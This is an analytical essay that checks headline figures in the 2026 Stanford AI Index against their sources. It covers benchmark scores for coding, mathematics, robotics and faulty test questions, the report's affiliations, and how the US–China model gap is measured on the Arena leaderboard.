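| o3 | 82.9% | 80.4% | 2.5 |

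If OpenAI's Video-MMMU score for GPT-5 were too high by the same 2.7 points, the corrected score would be 81.9%, still well above the students'.

The editors drew a second conclusion from the same leaderboard, about how much models learn from a video. Hu and colleagues measured this by asking the adaptation questions before and after the video. People improved by 33.1% and the best model, GPT-4o, by 15.6%, while about a third of the models did worse after watching. The conclusion may still hold for newer models, but the Index's evidence doesn't include them, and the OpenAI and Google announcements give only overall scores, which neither confirm nor refute it.

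Video-MMMU seems to be an unusually bad case. Google's announcement also has scores for several other benchmarks in the chapter. For two of them the Index prints a best score for 2025, and on those it was close:

| Benchmark | Best score for 2025 in the Index | Score in Google's announcement | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MMMU | 66.0% | 87.6% | 21.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38.3% | 41.0% | 2.7 |
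| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 93.8% | 0.8 |

The last two gaps are no larger than those between OpenAI and Vals AI on MMMU. Whether the editors use a leaderboard or an announcement makes little difference if the source is up to date. An editor could catch outdated leaderboards by checking whether they include the largest companies' latest models before writing about all models.

### MathArena and its changing contests

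MathArena takes its problems from new mathematics competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Its researchers test models soon after each competition, so the problems are less likely to have been in the training data. The disadvantage is that competitions differ in difficulty. The same problem affected the AI Index's machine translation scores in 2017, because the test texts changed every year.

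Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on MathArena rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. If the two figures came from different contests, easier problems in December could explain some or all of the rise.

The footnote links to MathArena's results for one contest, the HMMT of February 2026, which no model could have taken the previous November. The months on the chart are therefore probably when the models were released. If so, the best model released in November solved about 83% of the February problems, and the best one released in December solved 97% of the same problems.

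The chart's figure of 96.97% fits a single contest of 33 problems, because 32 correct answers out of 33 gives that score. In a contest of that size, the rise from 83% to 97% would be four or five more correct answers. The chart could still mix contests, because the link may be misleading, for instance if the website opens on its latest contest.

Whichever reading is right, "accuracy on MathArena" means little without the name of the contest. Other results from the same months show how far scores can vary with the problems:

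| Problems | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93.3% |
| MathArena, as charted by the Index | Best for the month | November 2025 | About 83% |
| MathArena Apex | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23.4% |
| MathArena, as charted by the Index | Best for the month | December 2025 | 97% |

The first score comes from OpenAI and the third from Google, which called 23.4% a new record on MathArena Apex, a separate set of problems from the same project. Reading all four rows as one series would wrongly suggest that AI got sharply worse at mathematics in the autumn and recovered by Christmas. The first row also shows that 83% was a poor baseline for measuring rapid progress, since GPT-5 had already scored ten points higher on the previous year's HMMT.

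### Who runs the Index

Stanford HAI calls the AI Index "an independent initiative" and describes the 2026 report as the most comprehensive "independently sourced" picture of AI's trajectory. The steering committee has 18 members, most of them academics. Five have company affiliations:

| Member | Company | Other affiliation listed | Credited on the technical chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | OECD | No |
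| James Manyika | Google | University of Oxford | No |
| Juan Carlos Niebles | Salesforce | Stanford University | Yes |
| Yoav Shoham | AI21 Labs | Stanford University | Yes |
| Terah Lyons | JPMorgan Chase | None | No |

All of these companies except JPMorgan Chase develop language models, and Anthropic and Google ranked first and third among companies in the Index's Arena chart. The report discloses these affiliations near the front, but its introduction and the chapter's methods paragraph do not state whether members step aside when the team picks benchmarks or writes about their employers.

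The Video-MMMU error made Google's models look worse than they were, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the committee skews the record in favour of its members' companies. It is only one case, and favouritism in the choice of benchmarks would be harder to detect because the team doesn't publish a list of the benchmarks it considered and rejected.

The chapter also draws on its contributors' own research. Sanmi Koyejo, one of its 15 contributors, co-wrote both the study behind its finding on faulty benchmark questions and the main critique of the Arena that it cites. Erik Brynjolfsson, another contributor, co-wrote the paper it uses to argue for testing people and AI together. The editors describe the study of faulty questions as the work of Stanford researchers but don't mention that one of them contributed to the chapter. Experts on evaluation are obvious people to ask for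 help with such a chapter, and they naturally know their own papers best, but a report should tell readers when it is citing its contributors.

Outside organisations support the Index with money and data. Google, Microsoft and ByteDance contributed to its start-up funding, and the 2026 edition lists supporting partners separately from analytics and research partners. It also credits seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn. Most of the seven supply figures on jobs, investment, software or talent, and only Epoch AI appears as a source in the technical chapter. Vals AI is the source for twice as many charts in that chapter as Epoch AI but is not on the list, presumably because the team copied its scores from public web pages.

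The authors also used AI companies' products to make the report. They refined and copy-edited their drafts with ChatGPT and Claude, and produced images with Gemini models. Copy-editing will not change the numbers in a chart, but it can change the text about them, for example by removing a qualification such as "listed". In the chapter's discussion of benchmarks, a link to a survey of test questions leaking into training data carries a tracking tag from ChatGPT. Somebody on the team may therefore have found the survey through ChatGPT, which goes beyond the disclosed copy-editing. That would be harmless as long as a person then read the survey.

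The AI Index is most easily called independent in the sense that Stanford's editors decide what to print. It is harder to call it independently sourced, because its rule is to accept company-reported results as accurate. The benchmark charts are only partly independently sourced. Their sources include Vals AI and Epoch AI, which are outside testers, but also the MLE-bench page of OpenAI, which develops models itself.

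### How soon the figures date

Stanford HAI published the 2026 edition in April and describes its benchmark scores as current to "early 2026". But the series have no single cut-off date, and some end well before others.

| Chart | Latest data |
|---|---|
| GAIA | September 2025 |
| MathArena | December 2025 |
| RLBench | January 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, MMMU | February 2026 |
| Arena history, ClockBench | March 2026 |

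The section on Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether models can build a complete web application, seems to combine results from two different dates. In the text, Stanford HAI gives GPT-5.2 a score of nearly 47% and says that several models scored below 15%. In the chart beside it, GPT-5.2 scores 53.5% and no model scores below 31%. The text also discusses GPT-5.3 Codex, which is missing from the chart. The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard changed after the team wrote the text, and they updated only the chart.

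A few months can make a large difference to the scores the Index records. When Google introduced Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025, it announced a record score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of visual puzzles. By February 2026, when the Index team took its data, a newer version of the system had reached 84.6%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The best system's failure rate fell from 55% to 15% in the three months before the Index's cut-off, and to 4% in the nine months after it.

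FrontierMath scores have risen even more. The 2026 edition gives 31.3% as the best score on the benchmark's hardest tier at the end of 2025, and the editors note that models still fail about two in three of those problems. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September. Todd doesn't name a tier, so the two figures can't be used to measure the rise on the hardest problems. Still, anyone who quoted the Index that autumn, five months after the edition came out, as evidence that AI fails most FrontierMath problems would have been badly out of date.

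## Three AI Index headline figures traced to their sources

The 2026 AI Index opens with a list of 15 takeaways, and its technical chapter adds 11 highlights. Three figures in these lists have a different meaning than they had in their sources: a coding score that rose to "near 100%", a 42% error rate in benchmark questions, and a 12% success rate for robots doing household tasks. All three come from careful measurements, and the chapter contains clues to the correct reading, but people who read only the lists will probably misunderstand them.

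### What "near 100%" means on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the fault, then writes a patch, a change to the code intended to fix it. Automated tests then check whether the patch works. Stanford HAI writes in its takeaways that performance rose within a year from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline".

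The figure comes from the chapter's overview chart, which gives each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. For three other benchmarks on the chart, Stanford HAI also prints the score and the baseline separately, so readers can recalculate the percentages.

| Benchmark | Best score | Human baseline | Percentage of human baseline | Tasks the best model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
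| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | 114.5% | 7.0% |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 11.8% |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 91.6% | 33.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | Not given | "Close to 100%" | 23.2% |

Two benchmarks with the same value on this scale can have very different failure rates. MMMU and SWE-bench Verified are both near 100%, but the best model fails about twice as often on SWE-bench Verified. The maximum value also varies by benchmark, since a perfect score would be 123% of the baseline on GPQA Diamond and 138% on OSWorld.

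OSWorld scores are more informative when compared with human performance. One of the chapter's highlights is that agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts", and VentureBeat opened its article on the Index with that failure rate. The computer science students who set the human baseline failed about 28% of the tasks. Stanford HAI says that the agents came within 6 percentage points of human performance, but VentureBeat left this out.

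The MMMU row slightly contradicts the takeaway that several models "meet or exceed" the human baseline on multimodal reasoning, which MMMU tests. The best model in the MMMU chart is still just below the best human expert. The claim would be true with the lower human reference from the 2025 edition, since the model would score about 107% of that reference. The text beside the overview chart more carefully says that models have "reached or approached" the human level.

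### The missing baseline

No score in the chapter comes close to 100% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus led the benchmark's leaderboard in February 2026 with 76.8%, and the chapter's timeline of model releases lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 77.2%. For scores like these to be near 100% of the human baseline, that baseline would have to be between roughly 77% and 81%.

Neither the chapter nor its methods appendix gives a human baseline for this benchmark, and it is unclear where one would come from. The tasks are based on fixes that human programmers wrote and the projects accepted, so the human solutions pass the automated tests by design. For this reason, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, treats the human score on those tests as 100%. Against that baseline, the best model would stand at 77%. The Index publishes the data behind its charts, and the baseline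 may be there, but the report itself should include it because readers need it to interpret the headline figure.

The starting figure of 60% is also odd, because the 2025 edition gave 71.7% as the best score for 2024. Dividing by a human baseline cannot explain the difference, since the baseline is at most 100% and dividing by it cannot lower a score. The editors must have used a lower score for 2024 than they did a year earlier. If the baseline was between 77% and 81%, then 60% of it is 46% to 49% of the tasks. That would fit METR's statement that the best models of early 2025 could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks.

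The team may have dropped OpenAI's o3 from the 2024 results. The 71.7% was OpenAI's own score for o3, a model it announced in December 2024 but did not release until April 2025. A source that covers only released models would show a lower top score for 2024. But the chapter dates o3's GPQA score to late 2024, so the team would have treated the same model differently on two benchmarks.

If the 2024 score were 71.7% and the assumed baseline stayed the same, performance would rise from about 90% of the human baseline to nearly 100%, instead of starting at 60%. The share of tasks solved would rise from 71.7% to about 77%.

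Even that comparison is imperfect, because the scores may come from different test set-ups. The Index's leaderboard chart uses only results from one standard agent program, so differences between its scores reflect the models, according to a footnote. OpenAI chose its own set-up for o3. The set-up can affect scores considerably. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page of its own test results, scores improved significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded the software around the models and changed the limits on how much text they could use.

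AI still improved substantially at coding in 2025. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks such as compiling code and setting up servers, the best score rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year. These scores would have made a better headline because they are simply the percentage of tasks solved.

### How the press reported it

Most versions of the SWE-bench figure omit the words "of meeting the human baseline". In the body of the chapter, Stanford HAI writes that performance rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". Readers can still work out the unit there, because the previous sentence mentions the baseline and a footnote to the chart explains the scale. They can't do so from the web page that presents the report, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which gives the rise only as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year".

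VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* both gave the version without the baseline. VentureBeat added that the benchmark measures how well models resolve real-world software issues. A reader of both sentences would conclude that AI agents can now fix almost every such issue, but the best model on the leaderboard left 116 of the 500 unfixed. Stanford's own web summary also omits the baseline, so the journalists are not solely to blame.

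VentureBeat's article got two other figures wrong, for different reasons. The Index reports a gain of 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, from under 10% to 38.3%. VentureBeat reported this as a 30% improvement, which greatly understates the gain, since a 30% improvement would raise a score of 10% only to 13%.

The other mistake concerns ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. Stanford HAI contrasts the mathematics gold medal of Google's Gemini Deep Think with the 50.1% that "the top model" scored on clocks. VentureBeat took the two to be the same model and reported that Gemini Deep Think had scored 50.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High leads the ClockBench chart with 50.6%, and Gemini Deep Think isn't in the chart. The Index made the confusion easier by giving two slightly different top scores and not naming the model in its summary.

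### Would a software project accept the patches?

Passing the automated tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported an experiment in which four software maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

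Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the original fault.

To measure the inconsistency, METR had the maintainers review 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

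METR adjusts its results with the same calculation the Index uses for its overview chart. However, METR explains where its baseline comes from and prints the unadjusted results, so readers can check how much the adjustment changes them.

The experiment probably understates what the models could do in normal use. Each model had one attempt at a task, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after criticism. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work, and expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better than the five in the study. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

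METR also looked at whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year and was no longer statistically significant.

### An error rate of 42%, or 42 questions?

Another highlight in the technical chapter is a warning of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". According to Stanford HAI, a review of nine benchmarks found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, the school-level mathematics test. The review used 997 GSM8K questions, so a 42% rate would mean about 419 were faulty.

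The source is a study by Stanford researchers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical method for finding faulty questions, because experts cannot check thousands of them by hand. They started from the fact that most benchmarks report a single overall score. This makes sense if all the questions measure one ability, in which case the chance of a correct answer follows the formula

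P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the difficulty of the question. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so models that answer one question correctly should also tend to do well on the others. If the stronger models do worse on a particular question, something may be wrong with it. The answer key may be mistaken, for example, so that models lose a mark for solving the problem correctly.

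One of the faulty GSM8K questions asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The scoring software accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong, even though the question gives prices to the cent. Another asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. The correct total is $2,180, but the answer key has $2,280 because its author added the wrong amount for one of the girls.

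For each benchmark, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by how suspicious their answer patterns were, and experts examined the top 50. The axis of the Index's chart is labelled "Precision@50", the share of those 50 questions that the experts confirmed as faulty. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a blog post about the study, defines the measure the same way. Precision@50 shows how well the method finds faulty questions, not how common they are in the benchmark. Similarly, if a tax office audits the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 tax returns and finds that 42 are false, it can't conclude that the same share of all 1,000 are false.

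Precision@50 for GSM8K is actually 84%, not 42%. According to the caption of the original chart, the number beside each bar is the count of faulty questions among the 50, so the experts confirmed 42 GSM8K questions as faulty. The Index team evidently copied the counts and added percent signs. Three other values in the Index's chart are 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible for a sample of 50, where each question counts for 2%.

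The table gives the corrected figures. The last column divides the number of confirmed faults by the total number of questions.

| Benchmark | Rate in the Index | Faulty among the 50 | Precision@50 | Total questions | Confirmed faults as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Math | 2% | 2 | 4% | 271 | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 2% | 2 | 4% | 500 | 0.4% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 6% | 6 | 12% | 252 | 2.4% |
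| MMLU Professional Medicine | 6% | 6 | 12% | 261 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 9% | 9 | 18% | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MedQA | 23% | 23 | 46% | 998 | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 26% | 26 | 52% | 560 | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 31% | 31 | 62% | 565 | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 42% | 42 | 84% | 997 | 4.2% |

The shares in the last column are minimums, because the experts in this part of the study reviewed no more than the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. They are also a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks, because 50 questions are about a fifth of MMLU Clinical Knowledge but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, and different experts reviewed different benchmarks.

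Another result in the paper shows that Precision@50 is not an error rate. Although the questions and their faults stayed the same, Precision@50 on GSM8K rose when the researchers included answers from more models, because the statistical method then worked better.

The share of faulty questions in GSM8K depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues label 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid, using annotations from an earlier review that looked for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. Their own expert found 16 more, for a total of 104 (10.4%). The paper's introduction, however, gives a rate of about 5%.

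Counting scoring faults such as the rejected "$7.00" raises the number sharply. When the researchers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions without selecting suspicious ones, they found about 30 faulty. About 28 of these had only a scoring problem, and about one each had ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. If the first 100 are typical, the rate on this definition is about 30%, which isn't so far from the Index's 42%. But most of those faults came from the software that scored the answers for one leaderboard, so running the same questions with a better scoring program could avoid them.

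Stanford had already published a much lower figure for the same study. In *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article that Stanford University (2025) also published in December 2025, Stanford HAI wrote that "as many as one in twenty are invalid". The phrase grammatically refers to benchmarks, but it must mean questions, because the study covered only nine benchmarks. Four months later the AI Index printed 42%, and VentureBeat repeated it as an error rate. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on both the study and the chapter, could have caught the mistake.

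The editors did label the chart's axis correctly and link to the paper. They also mention in the same paragraph that the method achieved "up to 84% precision", without noticing that this is the same result as the 42%. Their general warning about benchmarks is sound, since even a modest number of faulty questions can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier review's corrections and second from the top after them.

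### Robots in simulated homes

The chapter's highlight on robotics says that robots "succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". It contrasts this with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a test of simulated robot arms, and concludes that there is a wide gap between "predictable lab settings and unpredictable household environments". The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which also runs in simulation, so neither result involved a physical robot or a real home.

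Stanford HAI's section on robotics introduces BEHAVIOR-1K as "a simulation benchmark". The benchmark's paper, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), describes a simulator called OmniGibson that can handle fluids, flexible materials and the mixing of substances. The 60 people surveyed found its images clearly more realistic than those of rival simulators, but how the scenes look is weak evidence that a robot that succeeds in the simulator would succeed in a kitchen.

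The word "real" may have come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An earlier version of the benchmark had 100 activities that researchers picked themselves, while those in BEHAVIOR-1K came from a survey and are real household tasks in that sense. The list of takeaways at the front of the full report has only "12% of household tasks", which is better. But it keeps the contrast with lab settings, so readers will still picture robots failing in people's homes.

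The two benchmarks differ mainly in the length and difficulty of their tasks.

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation |
| Tasks | 18 short ones, such as picking up or stacking objects | Long household activities that require moving around |
| Measure | Average success rate | Share of tasks completed in full |
| Best result in the Index | 89.4% | 12.4% |

Task length alone could explain a gap this large. Suppose a household activity has *n* steps, a robot has an 89.4% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the whole activity. The chance of success is then 0.894^*n*, which is about 12% for 19 steps. In real tasks, robots can sometimes recover from an error, and some steps are harder than others. Still, a robot could succeed at 89% of short tasks and 12% of long ones even if the surroundings were equally predictable.

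The 12.4% is also the strictest score, since it counts only tasks that the competition's winner, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed. The winner scored 26% on the organisers' "Q-score", which gives partial credit for goals achieved within a task. The Index shows both numbers in its chart and explains the difference in a footnote, but its summary gives only the lower one. The claim that "robots succeed in only 12%" also describes only the best entry, as the next four teams completed between 5.2% and 11.4% of tasks.

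Another weakness of the contrast with RLBench is that the 89.4% covers only 18 of that benchmark's tasks. The leading system, EquAct, learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. The record on this subset was about 48% in 2022, so progress has been fast, but Stanford HAI notes that the tasks are relatively short and take place in a controlled simulation.

Robots could do better or worse than 12% in actual homes. Worn parts, poor lighting and people who get in the way should lower the rate. But simulators can get details such as friction wrong, and some companies train robots on data from physical machines, an approach that a competition in a simulator doesn't test. The chapter mentions that models from the company Physical Intelligence can fold laundry on several kinds of robot, but it gives no success rate.

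The chapter's most detailed evidence about physical robots comes from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid robot from Figure AI worked on the line for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That supports the claim that robots can work in structured settings, but the chapter has no comparable figure for homes. An accurate version of the highlight would say that the best system completed 12% of long household tasks in a simulator, and that nobody knows the rate for real households.

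## How the AI Index measures the gap between US and Chinese models

The 2026 AI Index also lists among its technical chapter's highlights that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It bases this on ratings from the Arena, the website where people vote between two anonymous answers. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The editors divide the 39-point difference by the lower rating and report that the US model leads by 2.7%.

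### A percentage with no fixed meaning

The 2.7%, like any percentage of an Arena rating, depends on where the operators start the scale. In its graphs, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets one older model, Mixtral, at 1,114 and places all the others relative to it. If the operators had set Mixtral at 2,114, the two leaders would have 2,503 and 2,464 points, and the US lead would be 1.6%. With Mixtral at 114, the lead would be 8.4%. In all three cases, Claude's expected win rate against the Chinese model is about 56%.

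The AI Index also says that the gap stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. A single-digit gap can still be large. A 9% lead over a model rated 1,464 is 132 points, which means winning 68% of the votes. The gap was also in the single digits in January 2024, at 9.26%, and the 2025 edition cited it as evidence that US models had "significantly outperformed" Chinese ones.

### Two figures for February 2025

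Both editions give an Arena gap for February 2025, and they disagree.

| Date of ratings | Edition | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in the Index | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The US lead grew from 1.7% to 2.7% between the headline figures of the 2025 and 2026 editions. In the 2026 edition's own series, it grew from 5 points to 39. The 2025 edition reported that the gap "closes". Despite the increase since then, the 2026 edition reported that it has "effectively closed".

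Random variation in the votes is unlikely to explain all of the widening. LLM Reference, a website that copies the Arena's ratings, gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way for the top model in late October 2026. If all four ratings in the 2026 series had margins of that size, the change in the gap would have a margin of about 18 points, and the gap widened by 34. The 5-point gap is too small to show which country was ahead, so "matched" is the safest of the descriptions in the 2026 chapter, which says that DeepSeek-R1 "trailed" the top US model, "briefly matched" it, and "matched and surpassed" the top US systems.

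The revision changed the models' ratings by different amounts. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, DeepSeek's rating for February 2025 rose by 38 points, and the rating of OpenAI's best model rose by 39. Google's best model, which had the highest rating in the 2025 edition at 1,385, can have gained at most 20 points, because the top US model for that month in the 2026 edition is OpenAI's o1, at 1,405. Google's lead over DeepSeek therefore shrank from 23 points to at most 5.

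A footnote in the 2026 edition suggests the reason. It says that the ratings come from the Arena's historical leaderboard with "Style Control On", and the 2025 charts have no such note. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced because voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. The ordinary method explains each vote by the difference in strength between the two models. Li and colleagues add terms for style:

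log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × (length difference) + γ₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Twenty extra words therefore count for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 words long than when they are 500 and 520. The votes determine the γ values, and length had the largest effect. When Li and colleagues first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

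If Google's best model of February 2025 won some of its votes through style, adjusting for style would lower its rating relative to DeepSeek-R1's, as happened in the Index. The two editions may also have used leaderboards from different days in February. Later changes of method are a less likely cause. In July 2025, Arena changed how it weights votes for frequently and rarely shown models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, but its public historical dataset contains each leaderboard as originally published, with and without style control. If the Index team used the same records, the July change would not have affected the February ratings.

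The adjusted series is probably better for comparing capability, since formatting such as bulleted lists doesn't make a model more capable. But the adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Li and colleagues point out that length and quality may go together, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The 2026 edition was right to use one method for the whole series, but its section on the two countries should have stated that the previous year's figure of 1.7% had become 0.4%.

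### The test scores that disappeared

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI used the Arena and also compared the best US and Chinese scores on four benchmarks. It gave these gaps in percentage points, which have a fixed meaning, unlike Arena scores.

| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
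| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (coding) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

Chinese models made large gains in 2024, but benchmark saturation explains part of the narrowing gap. Once the leading model is close to the maximum score, any competent rival model will end up within a few points of it. The gap remained widest on MMMU, where the best model, at 78.2%, still had room to improve.

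The 2026 edition's section on the two countries has only the Arena series, but some of the chapter's other charts include models from both, so readers can work out a gap themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.2% and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 87.8%. The difference is 3.4 percentage points, but Qwen3.5 made about 39% more errors. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use outside software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.5% and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored 72.4%, a gap of 5.1 points.

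### Picking the best of many variants

The highlight about the two countries depends entirely on the Arena, and according to the next highlight, a model's standing there may partly reflect "adaptation to the platform". That warning comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They mainly objected that a company could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the best rating. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

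Suppose that a company submits *N* copies of the same model. Their measured ratings will differ by chance, with a standard deviation σ. The highest of them will on average exceed the true rating by

expected excess = σ × c(*N*)

where c is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, if the errors follow a normal distribution. Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were 38 points apart, almost exactly the US–China gap of March 2026.

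LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a rating by only about 11 points, and that this advantage would vanish as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, though their paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated models arbitrarily.

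The two sides' estimates imply different values of σ in the formula. LMArena's 11 points correspond to a σ of about 5, which is a plausible amount of noise after thousands of votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions needs a σ of about 27, more than twice the noise in the experiment with identical copies. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between the versions, and new votes will not remove it. LMArena welcomes this, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

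That argument works only if the version that voters like best is also the most capable. To test whether a model can adapt to the Arena, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The programmer Simon Willison, disappointed with the operators' first public response, wrote that it skipped the central point, which is that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the system and hide useful information about how well they are doing.

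The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024, that any company may submit as many versions as the system can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in early 2025. Singh and colleagues disclose that their study grew out of their own experience submitting models.

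US companies probably gained more than Chinese ones from private testing and access to the Arena's data. Meta, Google and Amazon tested the most private versions in early 2025, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic received 62.8% of the data. Correcting for these advantages would probably have reduced the US lead and so strengthened the Index's conclusion. Chance should have had less effect by March 2026, because Arena says that since September 2025 it has tagged models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

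The Arena has another weakness that could make the gap look too small. Most people ask it fairly easy questions, and only 5.5% of prompts meet its own definition of expert level. If a US model won 75% of the votes against a Chinese model on those prompts and 50% on the rest, its overall win rate would be 0.055 × 75 + 0.945 × 50, or 51.4%. A lead of about 190 rating points on expert questions would shrink to about 10 points overall.

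### Estimates in months

Other organisations measure how long Chinese developers take to match an earlier US model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every frontier model has come from the United States. This conflicts with the AI Index's statement that the two countries have "traded places at the top of performance rankings multiple times" since early 2025. Both findings could be correct on their own measures, because a model can win a popularity vote without leading on a broad set of tests.

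The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In November 2025, CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It called that model the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but still behind the leading US models. It had reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's models earlier that year.

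These results are valuable because they are first-hand, but CAISI is not neutral. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, published the 2025 evaluation and described it as a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI therefore has some reason to look for weaknesses in Chinese models. But that motive does not explain why Epoch AI, a private research group, finds a lag of similar length.

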